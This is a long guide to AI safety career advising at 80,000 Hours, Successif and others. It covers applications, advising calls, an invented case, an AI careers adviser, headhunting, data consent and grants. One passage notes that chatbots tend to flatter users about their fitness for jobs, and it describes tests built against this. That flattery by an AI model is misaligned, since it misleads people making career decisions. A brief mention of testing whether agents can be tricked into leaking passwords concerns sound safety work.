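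The calls were still useful. The author chose five callers to keep up with, two of them through monthly check-ins. By July one mid-career programme manager had a place on a security residency, and at least five more people had applied to BlueDot's courses. Some of these people hadn't found BlueDot, Successif or SteadRise before, and a strict form might have lost them. The author was unsure whether a personal call was a good use of time for someone who would leave with only a passing interest, and suspected that videos and other mass media would suit that audience better. For anyone planning a similar appeal, a short form followed by a group introduction for beginners would probably keep most of the benefit and take far fewer hours.

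### Writing the application

An application to 80,000 Hours should give the reviewer enough to see what an adviser could do for this person in half an hour. Here is an invented example of a weak answer to the two questions:

> AI is changing everything, and I want to help make sure it benefits humanity. I'm a hard-working professional with excellent communication skills and a passion for technology. I'm open to any role where I can have an impact and would love your guidance on where to start.

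The writer may be very capable, but nobody could tell. She hasn't named a problem or an option, and an adviser who read this would have no idea which expert to introduce her to. On the five criteria, it shows an interest in social impact and little else. Here is how the same person might answer with more thought:

> I'm most worried about AI helping someone to make a biological weapon. I don't know whether company testing or government rules would do more to prevent it. I've worked in hospital laboratories for seven years, and for the last three I've led a team of nine that audits how labs handle dangerous samples. I've read *The Precipice* and your articles on biosecurity. I could apply to manage evaluations at a government AI institute, or stay here and join a committee on lab standards. My employer has offered me a promotion and wants an answer by 15 January. I can't tell whether two more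 years of management would help me move into AI safety or just delay the move.

This answer is better mainly because of its details. The size of the team and the nature of the audits are evidence of ability in a way that adjectives like "hard-working" are not. She admits what she doesn't know, which an adviser could help with. She also has to decide by a set date, which gives the team a reason to reply quickly. Her plan doesn't need to be finished yet. 80,000 Hours says that talking earlier in the planning may be better, because advisers can then help with the main uncertainties.

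Because software may make the decision, it's sensible to spell out what a well-informed human might guess. To a reader who doesn't know the company, "I run security for a payments company with two million customers" is much clearer than "I work at Sentinel". Applicants should also be honest about their interests. Someone who pretends to care most about AI may get past the higher bar but then spend the call discussing jobs she doesn't want. 80,000 Hours notes that people from under-represented backgrounds are often less willing to mention their achievements, so they in particular should check that the draft includes the best thing they have done.

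Many people wait too long to apply. In a 2023 guide to its calls, 80,000 Hours told readers not to "save" the call until they felt ready, because it's better to hear early that a plan needs changing, and advisees can still write to their adviser about big decisions later. One reader commented that they had put off applying for several months, then applied the night a friend pointed out that the preparation materials come after acceptance.

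The team prefers people who have done some reading, but a little is enough. Its rule of thumb is one item, such as the career guide, a ten-part podcast series, a book like *The Precipice* or an introductory course, provided the ideas appealed to the person. People who have finished one of these should apply, even without a plan, and others should choose one and set a date a few weeks away.

### After a rejection

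After being rejected, a higher education teacher who was unhappy in the job commented on the 2023 guide to ask whether the team had judged them beyond help or not in need of it. Applicants can get the same rejection email for either reason, or for several others. Reviewers make mistakes, some applicants would benefit more from reading the website's general advice first, and others are unlucky with their timing. Since 2025, an interest in a cause other than AI has also counted against applicants.

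A rejection is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability, and slightly better evidence about their fit with what 80,000 Hours currently wants. Rejection was also the usual result in 2024, when there were about 14 calls for every 100 applications. An applicant whose answers were about climate policy can reasonably conclude that another service would suit them better, and go to Probably Good. An applicant with ten years in security and a clear interest in AI has reason to suspect that her answers didn't show her strengths, and can ask for a re-review or apply to Successif.

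The team often suggests a book or someone else to talk to when it rejects applicants, and they can use its AI adviser straight away. Waiting for an advising call is no reason to delay job applications, since employers don't ask whether candidates have had one.

Reapplying is normal. The 2023 guide says the team won't consider reapplying after six months "the least bit spammy", and one adviser had spoken to many people whose first application failed. 80,000 Hours now sets no interval, so a new job or a decision to work on AI would justify applying again sooner. Without a change like that, a second application will probably look much like the first, so the time is better spent on a course or small project that gives reviewers something new to read.

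## Preparing for the call and what happens in it

Before the call, 80,000 Hours asks successful applicants to fill in a preparation document, which takes about an hour. Its questions cover how they define positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them most. In its 2023 guide to the calls, the team said advisees consistently named this document as one of the most valuable parts of advising, and that people could gain a lot of clarity from it "even without speaking to an advisor".

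Few people have probably worked out why they want a particular job. When readers asked 80,000 Hours what advice its advisers gave most often, one adviser said it was to be clear about your ultimate goals. Advisees would say they wanted a certain job, the adviser would ask why, and by the second "why?" many of them had no answer. It's better to discover this while preparing than five minutes into a half-hour call.

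If much of the benefit comes from an hour of writing, advisees would have gained some of what they credit to the call without an adviser. The team more or less accepts this. It tells people it can't meet with that they can get a lot of the value by reading its career guide, spending an hour on the questions and sending their answers to someone they trust. Anyone can copy the document. People who have already read the guide can instead use 80,000 Hours' *Career planning template* to produce a draft plan, questions to ask other people and a list of next steps.

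When advisees' written answers lack detail, advisers spend part of the call filling the gaps. Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisers until 2023, said they often had only a few pages about a person, and sometimes less, because not everyone put much time into the document. He trained advisers to start by asking for the missing information, check their understanding with the advisee, and quickly learn enough to give useful advice. If this takes ten minutes, it uses a third of the call on facts the advisee could have written down.

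The most useful facts for an advisee to add are practical ones, which questions about values may not bring out: how long her savings will last, where she can live, who depends on her, which jobs she has applied for, and how far she got. It also helps to say which of her wishes she would give up first. If the adviser learns only in the twenty-fifth minute that she can't leave Lisbon, they may have spent most of the call on jobs in London.

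Advisees who struggle to start writing can talk through the questions with the AI adviser described below. 80,000 Hours released a test version in late 2025, partly to help people prepare for calls.

### The agenda

The 2023 guide sets out what advisers usually cover with someone early in her career:

1. her current situation, and what she will do if nothing changes
2. what the world needs, leaving her skills aside: which problems are most pressing, what makes them so and how they fit her values
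3. which of those problems she could make progress on, given her aptitudes, skills and interests
4. long-run paths: the work she could see herself doing for years, the skills and experience it requires, and ways to test whether it suits her
5. any immediate decision, such as a choice between two offers
6. what she is still unsure about, and how she could find out
7. what she will do in the next week, month, six months and year, written down with dates

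Leaving skills aside at first stops a chemistry graduate from considering only the problems that need chemists. But seven topics in half an hour leaves about four minutes for each, so no adviser can cover them all well. In its May 2026 advert for new advisers, 80,000 Hours describes the judgements they make during a call: what the person could do better than others, whether she has a realistic picture of the problem, and which introduction or objection is most likely to change what she does next. Advisers can spend less time on the early topics if she has filled in the document well.

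People who have already committed to a field get somewhat different questions. One is about their theory of change, a step-by-step account of how their work would lead to the result they want. Someone who plans to write reports on AI regulation would have to say who will read them and what those readers will do differently. These calls have probably become more common now that the team focuses on experienced people, many of whom have chosen their field and want a second opinion on one decision.

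Advisers aren't supposed to tell people what to do. Lawsen described the usual advice as a next step, a test, something to read or a question to look into, with the adviser's reasons for suggesting it. When an advisee wanted both to live in a certain city and to take a job that would require moving, he would point out that she had to choose, then usually leave her to think about it and talk to the people it affected.

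The 2026 advert emphasizes persuasion more. In it, the team says that many conversations are meant to change how an advisee sees a problem or her own part in solving it, and that it wants advisers who can "push back credibly" on senior people. An adviser can argue hard and still leave the decision to the advisee, but in a short call the adviser has the advantage of having had the same argument with hundreds of people.

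In the team's 2023 question session, a reader worried that an adviser who knew little about someone might push her towards a poor fit, and that she might keep quiet because the adviser also makes introductions and suggests names to employers. Lawsen replied that he and his colleagues spent far more time reassuring people than pressing them, though he acknowledged that his impression came from a selected group. He also said that someone who tells an adviser what she thinks he wants to hear is likely to get bad advice. That seems right, but it leaves the advisee, the less experienced of the two, to deal with the problem. She can reduce it by asking the adviser how confident he is and what would change his mind.

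Some of the advice has little to do with AI. The team often meets people who think they must sacrifice their health or happiness to do good, and advises them to build a life they can sustain. It also tells people not to read much into a couple of failed applications. One adviser's rule of thumb was to consider building skills in industry after ten rejections without an interview, though she admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary. Some posts attract hundreds of applicants, so even a strong candidate could get ten such rejections.

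An adviser may not be the only person who learns what an advisee says. In 2023 the team recorded the great majority of calls, with permission, and shared many of them with colleagues for feedback. According to 80,000 Hours' *Website Privacy Notice* (2026), AI systems now transcribe calls and help draft the follow-up emails, and the organisation makes sure that nobody uses advisees' personal information to train AI models. An advisee who is thinking of leaving a small organisation or wants to discuss a conflict at work can ask by email for her details to stay between her and the adviser. The team tries to meet reasonable requests, with exceptions for legal duties and people's safety. It's better to ask before the call, because a remark is harder to withdraw once several people have read it.

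### What advisers leave out

Advisers at 80,000 Hours can't hire anyone, and they don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or practise interviews. They also try not to spend the call on the details of getting into a particular programme, such as a PhD. The team thinks other services can help with these things as well or better, and it doesn't want to help advisees "win zero-sum competitions for roles". Coaching one of two equally good candidates changes who gets the job but does nothing for AI safety.

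The argument is weaker when the employer can't tell who is better. Organisations in the field have trouble judging credentials from other industries, so a former hospital manager may lose to a weaker candidate whose CV uses familiar words. Helping her rewrite her CV would get the employer a better manager. Most of Successif's advisees are in this position, so it makes sense for Successif to comment on applications and hold mock interviews. An 80,000 Hours advisee who needs the same help can go to Successif if she has enough experience. Otherwise she can ask a friend who hires people, or use a chatbot.

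### Successif's sessions

In July 2025 Successif described the obstacles its advisers had met in their 400 or more sessions, but it didn't count how many people faced each one. A 2023 list drew on 102 former advisees, only 38 of whom had named AI safety as an interest when they applied. Both accounts are therefore good guides to the difficulties an adviser may meet, but they provide little evidence of how common each one is.

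Many advisees don't know where to start. They send a few applications, have a couple of introductory calls and lose heart when nothing comes of them. Successif tells them they need "a bucketful of things, not just a few". Its advisers choose courses and reading to suit each person's background and target roles, agree on specific tasks, and check at later sessions whether the tasks are done.

Others doubt that they have anything to offer. People who were experts in their old field feel like beginners, and believe they are too old or not clever enough for work on AI. Advisers keep asking why they think so until it becomes clear how little evidence they have for it. In 2023 Successif reported that women in particular applied for jobs below their level and played down their achievements in interviews. Its advisers bluntly told women who feared they weren't qualified that they might as well apply,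 because the employer would turn them down if that was true.

Self-doubt also leads people to study for too long, because studying carries no risk of rejection. One Successif staff member said some advisees kept learning concepts when a lack of knowledge was no longer what held them back. Advisers steer them towards work they can show an employer, such as a published article, a replication of a research paper or a freelance project. One advisee offered four organisations help with managing people and measuring results, in commitments ranging from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. None of the openings had been advertised, and the work eventually led to a seat on an AI safety organisation's advisory board.

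Successif says that some posts attract over a thousand applicants, and its advisers try to make rejection feel like a normal part of the job search. One successful advisee set herself a monthly target of five declined applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Another talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, and thought the conversations had helped a lot because they led to a referral. Successif has also seen people succeed after only a few conversations. These stories are from people who found jobs, and others may have had 100 conversations without finding one.

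Practical fears matter as much as psychological ones. The 2023 list includes a lower salary, moving a family, and losing independence in a more junior role. Some people also feel guilty about leaving a long-time team or employer. Successif found that it spent much of its advising time "giving permission", which meant telling people it was all right to leave a corporate job, turn down an offer others were pressing on them, or write to someone they admired. It called this the easiest way to get people moving. But the adviser doesn't lose a salary if the move fails, so the two of them should go through the advisee's finances before the adviser gives permission to resign.

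Moneer, an adviser at Successif, took this approach in writing in *AMA*, a July 2025 question session with advisers from four services. A software engineer with ten years' experience said that travel and after-work socialising exhausted him, and wondered whether he should stay in the corporate world and donate. Moneer listed kinds of work that suit people who prefer to concentrate alone, including technical AI safety research. He advised making culture one of the criteria for choosing an organisation, and using the hiring process to find out about remote work and how colleagues communicate. He agreed that donating was a good option, and asked what small test the engineer could run that week or month. In a series of sessions, unlike in a single forum reply, the next conversation could start with how the test went.

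### One call or several

Giving each person a single call lets advisers help more people in the limited time they have. One adviser at 80,000 Hours estimated that each advisee took about two and a quarter hours of work, including preparation, notes, introductions and emails. A second call would need less preparation, but it would still use time that could go to someone who hasn't had a first. Many people also don't need a second call. For example, one call can be enough for someone who has a single decision to make, or who has a good plan and may only want to confirm it.

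Several sessions help most when the first one ends in a test, such as the adviser suggesting that the advisee write a short research report to see whether she likes the work. The result arrives weeks later and may be hard to interpret. She may have hated the topic but would enjoy the same work on another one, and an adviser who knows her can ask. Repeated sessions also show what people do, which can differ from what they say. An advisee may sincerely say that she is applying widely, and the adviser may learn only six weeks later that she has sent two applications.

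Long advising relationships also have drawbacks. Advisees may come to rely on the adviser for decisions they could make themselves, and an adviser who helped design a plan may be slow to admit that it has failed. A simple comparison of outcomes would not show which model works better, because the people who keep coming back may be the most determined or the ones having the most trouble.

Single-call and multi-session advising overlap, since many of Successif's advisees have only a few sessions and 80,000 Hours advisers sometimes stay in touch after one call. Someone who gets only one call can copy the most useful part of the longer model, the follow-up, by asking a friend to check on their plan on a fixed date.

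### An invented example

Ruth isn't real, and neither is her adviser. She is 34 and has been a software engineer in Leeds for eleven years, the last four of them working on the login system of an online bank. Her contract ends on 31 December. She spends £2,400 a month and has £9,600 saved, which is enough for four months. She has a place on a twelve-week AI safety fellowship that starts on 4 January and pays £6,000 in total. She also has an offer of a permanent security job at a company that makes software for hospitals, and the company wants an answer by 11 December. Her advising call is on 1 December. In the preparation document she writes:

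> I'd like my work to prevent something terrible. I worry most about someone stealing a powerful AI model and using it to attack hospitals or power grids. I'm less sure about AI systems turning on us by themselves, and I've only read two articles about that. On the fellowship I'd test how easily AI agents can be tricked into leaking passwords. Taking it feels right, and taking the hospital job feels cowardly. But I only have four months' savings, and I can't move because my father lives with me. I applied for one job at an AI safety organisation in the spring and heard nothing. Should I take the fellowship?

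These notes give the adviser most of what he would otherwise have to ask. They also suggest that she hasn't worked out what the fellowship would cost her, so he starts there. January to March will cost her £7,200 and the fellowship pays £6,000. She would finish with £8,400, which would last until the middle of July. If she has no offer in AI safety by 1 May, she can start looking for ordinary engineering work with about ten weeks of money left, and it took her seven weeks to find the hospital job. Four months' savings isn't much, but it's enough for this plan if she keeps to that date.

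Next he asks what she wants to be doing in three years, and she says protecting AI models from theft. A year or two of security work at the hospital company would help with that, so taking the job wouldn't be cowardly. Successif has recommended similar detours, such as an ordinary auditing job as preparation for auditing AI. But the fellowship, unlike the hospital company, can offer her a supervisor in AI safety who has seen her work and can recommend her.

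He also asks why neither option is a paid job in AI security. Ruth had taken one unanswered application as proof that she wasn't ready. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser Sudhanshu Kasewa told an engineer with 20 years' experience to try working directly on the most important problem first, unless there was evidence that new skills were needed. Ruth has less experience, but one unanswered application isn't evidence that she needs new skills. Ruth's adviser names two employers that hire remotely and offers to introduce her to someone who did the fellowship last year.

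Ruth asks what he would do. He says he leans towards the fellowship, at about 65 to 35, because she could get another engineering job if it led nowhere. He would change his mind if most of last year's fellows had struggled to find work afterwards. They spend the last five minutes writing down what she will do:

- 2 December: ask the fellowship's organisers what last year's participants were doing three months after it ended, and whether they would hold her place until the next round
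- 2 December: ask the hospital company whether she could answer by 18 December, or start in April
- by 6 December: apply to the two AI security employers
- by 9 December: talk to the former fellow
- 10 December: decide, and tell both organisations unless the company has given her more time
- 1 May, if she has done the fellowship and has no offer: start applying for ordinary jobs

The two emails on 2 December have no downside for her and might remove the conflict. If the company can wait until April, she can do both.

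The date most likely to slip is 1 May. By then Ruth may have an interview coming up at an organisation she admires, and waiting two more weeks will seem reasonable, and then another two. After a single call, no adviser will be there to object. She has enough experience for Successif, so she could also apply there. Failing that, she could tell her sister the date and ask her to ring.

### The AI adviser

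Someone who can't get a call, or can't wait for one, can try something similar with the AI adviser from 80,000 Hours. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026), which announced the tool, explains that it runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, with added guidelines for career advice, a search of the 80,000 Hours job board and a career quiz. It stores what users tell it between conversations and can email them about deadlines. Users can upload a CV and can choose to let 80,000 Hours add their details to the database it searches on behalf of employers.

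The team didn't train the model further on its own material. JP Addison, who wrote the announcement, says that Fable's original training already covered 80,000 Hours' ideas, and that the team instructs it to search for content when details or recent developments matter. A likely drawback is that the model could mix old advice with new when it answers without searching, because 80,000 Hours has changed its focus a lot since 2025. Users can ask it to look up the current article before relying on a claim about what 80,000 Hours recommends.

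Chatbots tend to tell people that they would be great at whatever job they mention, and Addison considers the work done to prevent this the AI adviser's biggest advantage over an ordinary chatbot. The team wrote test cases in which a "rationally pessimistic user" correctly suspects that a job is too much of a stretch for now, to check that the AI adviser doesn't reply with meaningless encouragement. These are good tests for false encouragement, but a model that simply agreed with whatever users said about themselves would also pass them. Successif's advisers keep meeting people who are wrongly convinced that they can't do a job, and the announcement includes no test for this. Until there is one, someone prone to self-doubt should ask the AI adviser to argue that they are ready before asking it to argue that they aren't.

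Users have rated the AI adviser 6.0 out of 7 on average, from 911 responses. The rating question appears after the adviser's fourth message and asks how they are finding the experience. People who gave up earlier never see it, and nobody has yet had time to act on the advice. Based on this score, people who stay for a few messages mostly like the conversation, but it doesn't measure whether they made better choices. It also isn't comparable with ratings of human calls, which the team has asked people to score for usefulness.

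Addison has seen the AI adviser make claims with more or less confidence than the evidence justified, and he recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. He says it will help someone find a job in animal welfare if asked, but will bring up AI safety if asked which cause to choose. 80,000 Hours also states under the chat box that "Admins may review conversations", so users should leave out their employer's secrets and anything about a colleague they wouldn't email to a stranger.

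| | Human adviser at 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours' AI adviser | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By application; reply in two to three weeks | Immediate, open to anyone | Immediate |
| Time | Usually one call of about half an hour | As long as the user wants | As long as the user wants, within the product's limits |
| Jobs | What the adviser hears from employers | Everything on the 80,000 Hours job board | Whatever it finds online |
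| Memory of the person | Documents and notes from the call | Stored between conversations | Depends on the product and how the user has set it up |
| Introductions | Yes, when the adviser knows someone suitable | None in the chat; users can join the headhunting database | None |
| Who may see it | The team, unless the advisee asks for confidentiality | 80,000 Hours administrators | Depends on the provider |

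The second and third columns differ less than the first and second do. Addison admits that much of what the AI adviser offers is advice from a leading model, which anyone can get elsewhere. Someone who has spent months telling her own chatbot about her work may get better answers from it. He suggests trying both. She can compare them fairly by giving each the same CV and the same advert for a job she knows is slightly beyond her, then seeing which one mentions the requirement she doesn't meet.

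Good research on AI careers guidance is still scarce. For *Integrating AI and Human Careers Guidance in Higher Education*, Kate Robertson (2026) interviewed eleven careers professionals at UK universities, including both keen users of AI and sceptics. They found AI very useful for drafting CVs, preparing for interviews and analysing the job market, but thought that empathy, trust and helping someone reflect still needed a person. They are probably good judges of AI's usefulness for the first set of tasks, since they see the results in their work. They may be less reliable on the second, because they were judging whether software could do the most valued part of their own job, and Robertson didn't interview students or measure what happened to them. One interviewee complained that "Everybody's CV ends up reading the same", which is a practical concern for anyone competing with hundreds of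 other applicants.

The interviews suggest a sensible division of labour between AI and human advisers. AI is strongest on the tasks that 80,000 Hours' advisers leave out, such as interview practice and CV editing, so advisees can do these with a chatbot and use the call for what a chatbot can't do. A human adviser may know that an organisation is about to hire, or that a manager there is hard to work for, and can put her own reputation behind an introduction. The difference is less clear on questions of values, because some people will think more honestly with a patient chatbot than with someone they hope will recommend them.

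A reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement suggested using what the AI adviser learns about people to decide whom the human advisers should speak to, since application forms contain so little information. This would probably improve the choice, but it would also make every chat part of an application, which would give users a reason to hide the doubts they most need to talk about.

### When a call goes badly

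The team's own standard is that an advisee should leave with concrete next steps and a clearer idea of how to have an impact. She can usually tell when a call has fallen short. The adviser may have spent most of it explaining things she had already covered in the document, made suggestions that would suit anyone with her job title, recommended a move without giving reasons, or sounded equally sure about everything. Another bad sign is that she agreed to something on the call and later felt relieved at the thought of not doing it.

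Discomfort alone is a poor sign of whether a call was useful. An adviser who tells a manager that employers won't care about her new certificate may have saved her a year, while a warm conversation that ends with no plan has achieved little.

The advisee can fix some problems during the call by telling the adviser that he has misunderstood her situation, or by asking with five minutes left what she should do by Friday. Afterwards, she can send a short email to correct a wrong assumption and ask whether the advice still stands, ideally within a day or two, while the adviser remembers the conversation.

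She can also report the problem. When Lawsen described the system in 2023, advisees got a feedback form right after the call, and later surveys asked about the quality of the advice and any harm it had done. The first form wasn't anonymous, because its timing could have identified the advisee, but people could answer the later surveys anonymously. Among the few who said the programme had harmed them, the most common complaint was about being turned down for a call, though people with worse experiences may not have answered. Lawsen twice spent between five and ten hours investigating concerns about current or former advisers. Both times he was satisfied that no risk remained, though he was judging a team he had managed. The team now expects advisers to report their own bad calls, since their manager can't sit in on every call, but an adviser may not know that a call was bad unless the advisee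 tells someone.

For a second opinion, she can reapply to 80,000 Hours and choose a different adviser, although the team doesn't promise further calls. Going to another service is often quicker, and the adviser there won't have seen the first one's notes. Until then, she should hold off on anything she can't undo, such as resigning from her job, but she can email a researcher or start a weekend project with little risk, even if she doubts the first adviser's suggestions. A good adviser will understand if she waits a week before making a bigger decision.

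## After the call: introductions, jobs and grants

After a call, the advisee does most of the follow-up work herself, such as sending applications or reading about a problem. The adviser can also introduce her to someone, recommend her when employers ask 80,000 Hours for candidates, or point her to funders who support career changes. An introduction can lead to a conversation within a week. Funders usually take between two weeks and three months to decide, and headhunting may lead to nothing for years.

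### Introductions

80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators in 2025, roughly one for each call it expected to hold that year. It doesn't publish how many introductions each advisee received, but presumably some got three or four and many got none.

In *How to have high impact conversations*, the then head of 80,000 Hours' one-on-one team wrote that one of the main aims of a call was working out whom the advisee should talk to. The obvious example is a hiring manager who needs someone with exactly the advisee's background. Advisees have also benefited from hearing what a job is like day to day, how someone got into it, and facts about a field that outsiders can't easily find. Meeting someone who works in a field also makes it easier to imagine joining it. One reader who had several of these conversations commented that even apparently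 generic career stories were surprisingly helpful, because people mentioned details about who was entering a field and how.

An advisee is more likely to get an introduction if she asks a question that a particular person could answer. If she says she wants to learn about AI policy, the adviser could name many people and has no reason to choose one, but he may think of two people if she asks whether anyone has moved from a hospital regulator into testing AI models. Advisers also depend on the goodwill of the experts they introduce people to, so they probably hesitate to make an introduction when the answer is on a website. It's reasonable for her to ask directly, a few minutes before the call ends, whether there is anyone she should talk to.

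The adviser then writes an email that gives each person some context on the other. The advisee can make this easier, and more accurate, by sending him a paragraph to paste in. Ruth, the invented engineer from the last section, might send this about the former fellow her adviser offered to introduce:

> I'm a software engineer in Leeds, and for the last four years I've worked on the login system of an online bank. I have a place on the fellowship you did last year and need to decide by 10 December whether to take it or accept a security job. I'd like to ask what people in your group were doing three months after it ended, and how useful the supervision was to anyone who already had engineering experience. Twenty minutes by phone before the 9th would be plenty, or a few lines by email if that's easier.

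The former fellow can see why Ruth is asking him in particular, how much she is asking of him, and when a reply would no longer be useful. If he's busy, he can still answer the first question in one sentence. She has left out her savings and her father, which her adviser needed to know about but a stranger doesn't.

An advisee should reply to an introduction within a day and offer some times. 80,000 Hours tells its experts that they can ask for a list of questions in advance, so she may as well send one unasked. It also tells them that they can decline to give an opinion, or give one and mention that others disagree. She can ask who would disagree and why, which matters because AI safety experts differ about basic questions. Before the conversation ends, she can also ask whom else to talk to, so that she won't need the adviser for the next introduction.

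Someone whose adviser knows nobody suitable can write to people directly. The head of the one-on-one team recommended this and thought people were often happy to be asked. Many don't offer such calls because they are more aware of how far they have to go than of what they've achieved.

80,000 Hours quotes the researcher Zac Kenton, who says introductions played a big part in his getting an internship at the research institute Mila. He now works at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours picks the testimonials on its advising page, and it doesn't publish how many of the 1,500 introductions led to a job or even a reply.

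### From an employer's request to a shortlist

An advisee may never know that 80,000 Hours' headhunters have considered her for a job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advert from August 2026, a search usually runs like this:

1. A hiring manager tells the team about the post, often in a call of 15 to 30 minutes.
2. A headhunter uses Claude to draft a scoring guide for the post and adjusts it.
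3. An AI system searches the database of more than 16,000 candidates against that guide.
4. The headhunter looks at the top 100 to 300 people and sends the employer those worth considering, plus anyone else who comes to mind.
5. The hiring manager comments on the first list, and the headhunter refines it.
6. The hiring manager writes to the people who look promising, and asks them to apply or to suggest someone else.

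The headhunter's work stops there. The team doesn't persuade candidates to take a job or help the employer assess them, so someone who hears from a hiring manager still has to go through the usual interviews and work tests.

A search takes a headhunter two to five hours. Even if she spent all of that time reading about the top 100 to 300 people, she would have only 24 seconds to three minutes for each, and the call and the scoring guide take time too. She can therefore easily pass over an ideal candidate whose profile gives only job titles.

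### Automation and the return to human searches

80,000 Hours ran a headhunting programme from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and because it was running too many programmes for a team of its size. By 2023 its staff knew more people's careers, and employers were offering more jobs in AI safety, policy and security. Staff also expected transformative AI sooner than before, so they put more value on programmes that have an effect quickly. They restarted headhunting that year and ran 98 searches, followed by 129 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of names they sent to employers rose from 1,416 to 3,960, and the average list grew from 14 names to 31.

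In April 2025 the team launched an almost fully automated version. The hiring manager filled in a form, an AI system generated a list, and a member of staff checked it. This took about five minutes of human work, and the employer had the list within two business days. The team ran 100 searches between April and June 2025, up from a previous quarterly record of 47. It said it didn't know how well the automated lists compared with those people had put together.

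By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had moved its effort from improving the automated searches to helping human headhunters search with AI, because it thought "a few excellent searches for top orgs" were worth more than many good ones. It also expected to learn from the human searches how to improve the automated tool. The team cut back its searches in the last quarter of 2025 while it recruited a specialist to work on the product. Even so, it counted 647 "strong new leads" in those three months, meaning people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known about before.

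The results so far are mostly about volume. Between April and June 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted its candidates more than 2,000 times. Searches were up 51% on the previous quarter and contacts were 2.7 times as high, according to *Talent Database Lead*, another 80,000 Hours advert from that August. A careful search still takes two to five hours, as it did in 2024, so AI hasn't made it any quicker. AI lets a headhunter draw on many more people in the same time, but the team has also grown, which must account for part of the increase. 80,000 Hours hasn't published a comparison of how often automated and human lists lead to a hire, which would be the best test of its change of direction.

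In mid-2025 the team could comfortably deliver 10 to 20 lists a week, and what it mainly lacked was good jobs to run searches for. A year later it was getting more requests than it could handle. It also now considers the quality of its information about candidates one of its biggest constraints, and advisees can do a little to improve that information.

### What a place on the list is worth

80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-six chance that the person an employer hires is on the list of candidates the organization sent. If lists still average 31 names, as they did in 2024, each candidate has about a 1 in 186 chance of being hired. Hiring managers contacted about 11 people per search, so a candidate they contact has roughly a 1 in 64 chance.

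These figures are averages across very different posts, calculated as if every search ended in one hire. An experienced security manager on a list for a security job will have much better odds than a recent graduate near the bottom of a list for a general role. Even the lower figure is better than the odds of applying cold to the special-projects post that drew 670 applications, though headhunters only list people who already look suitable.

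The odds of getting a job because of the list are lower, since some people on it would have applied anyway. Between the restart in 2023 and mid-2025, the team ran 491 searches and knew of 24 placements that its lists had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases in 2025, the person hadn't applied by another route and the employer wasn't otherwise considering them. Some placements probably went unreported and others came too late for the count, so the true rate was higher. De Santis gives a more recent total of more than 40 people placed since 2025. That is about one for every 400 people now in the database, over a little more than a year and a half.

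The database also lacks many of the people employers want. About half of those eventually hired for the posts 80,000 Hours searched for had never been in it, and for the most important searches the figure was closer to two-thirds. Combined with the one-in-six estimate, this means that out of every 12 people hired, roughly six weren't in the database, two were on the list, and four were in the database but not on the list. The headhunters therefore missed about two-thirds of the hires who were in the database. Some of them may have been left off for good reasons, such as the employer already knowing them, but the team says it overlooks people when it doesn't know enough about their experience, strengths or interests.

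An advisee can send her adviser one email with details that CVs rarely include, such as how large or difficult her work was, where she would be willing to live, the lowest salary she could accept, and which kinds of job she would turn down. On a CV, "managed a team" could mean two interns or 40 engineers. It also helps to keep her LinkedIn profile up to date, since headhunters use it to make quick decisions.

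Probably Good tried headhunting on a much smaller scale. By spring 2026 its advisers had searched for candidates for 11 jobs and made more than 240 referrals. That is about 22 per job, so a referral was more like a place on one of 80,000 Hours' lists than a personal recommendation. Probably Good didn't report how many of the 11 jobs went to people it had referred. It then paused the work to concentrate on advising, because the advisers had been doing it very part-time alongside their calls, but it still thinks an ambitious version would probably be worth running. Its advisees now have to join 80,000 Hours' database as well if they want headhunters to find them.

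### Consent and personal data

80,000 Hours shares an advisee's details with an employer or expert only with her explicit consent, according to its privacy notice. 80,000 Hours also says it never takes payment for sharing them, leaves out sensitive or unnecessary information, and asks recipients not to add people to mass mailing lists. Its earlier *Recruiting terms & privacy policy* (2019), in force until July 2025, treated applying for or using the service as consent.

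The promise covers sharing, but the team can do a good deal before it shares anything. It may collect information from LinkedIn and other public sources for headhunting, and other organisations may pass on details of people who have applied to them or worked for them. It uses AI systems to draft lists and to write notes on individual candidates for hiring managers. When assessing whether someone suits a role, 80,000 Hours relies on its "legitimate interests", a ground in UK data protection law that doesn't require consent, so it may consider people for jobs without their having asked.

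Employers may report back on whether the people on a list reached an interview, a work test or a job, usually as totals but sometimes with names. If someone referred the advisee to the advising service, 80,000 Hours may tell that person whether the advisee's application succeeded, unless the advisee opts out on the form.

The rules are likely to keep changing. In August 2026 the organisation was recruiting someone to get more candidate data, partly through agreements with fellowships and training programmes, and to improve its rules on data sources and consent. Someone who has done a fellowship could reasonably ask its organisers whether they share participants' details.

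Advisees can withdraw consent by email at any time. They can also ask for a copy of their data or ask for it to be deleted, although 80,000 Hours decides deletion requests case by case. Withdrawing won't remove a name from a list that an employer already has. This matters most to people who already work in AI safety, because their manager may know managers at several organisations that use the service. They should tell the adviser which organisations mustn't see their name before agreeing to anything.

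### Grants for individuals

Some career changes stall because the person can't afford several months without a salary. Advisers can suggest a funder or introduce the advisee to someone there, and 80,000 Hours quotes Kenton as saying that the team helped him win a grant for research related to AI safety. 80,000 Hours has also made some small grants itself. In May 2026 it was looking for an adviser who could assess those grants and develop a clearer strategy for when a small sum unblocks a career move. It hasn't announced the size of its grants or a way to apply, so the only route is to tell the adviser exactly what the obstacle is and how much money would remove it. A specific request, such as "I need £900 to attend a two-week course", is easier to act on than a general worry about money.

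BlueDot Impact is the most obvious funder for a full-time career change. By late November 2026, it had awarded $5.6 million in 89 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, the application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. Applicants supply examples of recent work, milestones, a simple budget and an explanation of how the work could help reduce catastrophic risks. They need evidence that they have already started, such as a piece of research or policy writing, or strong achievements in another field. They don't need to have taken a BlueDot course or to have settled exactly how they will contribute.

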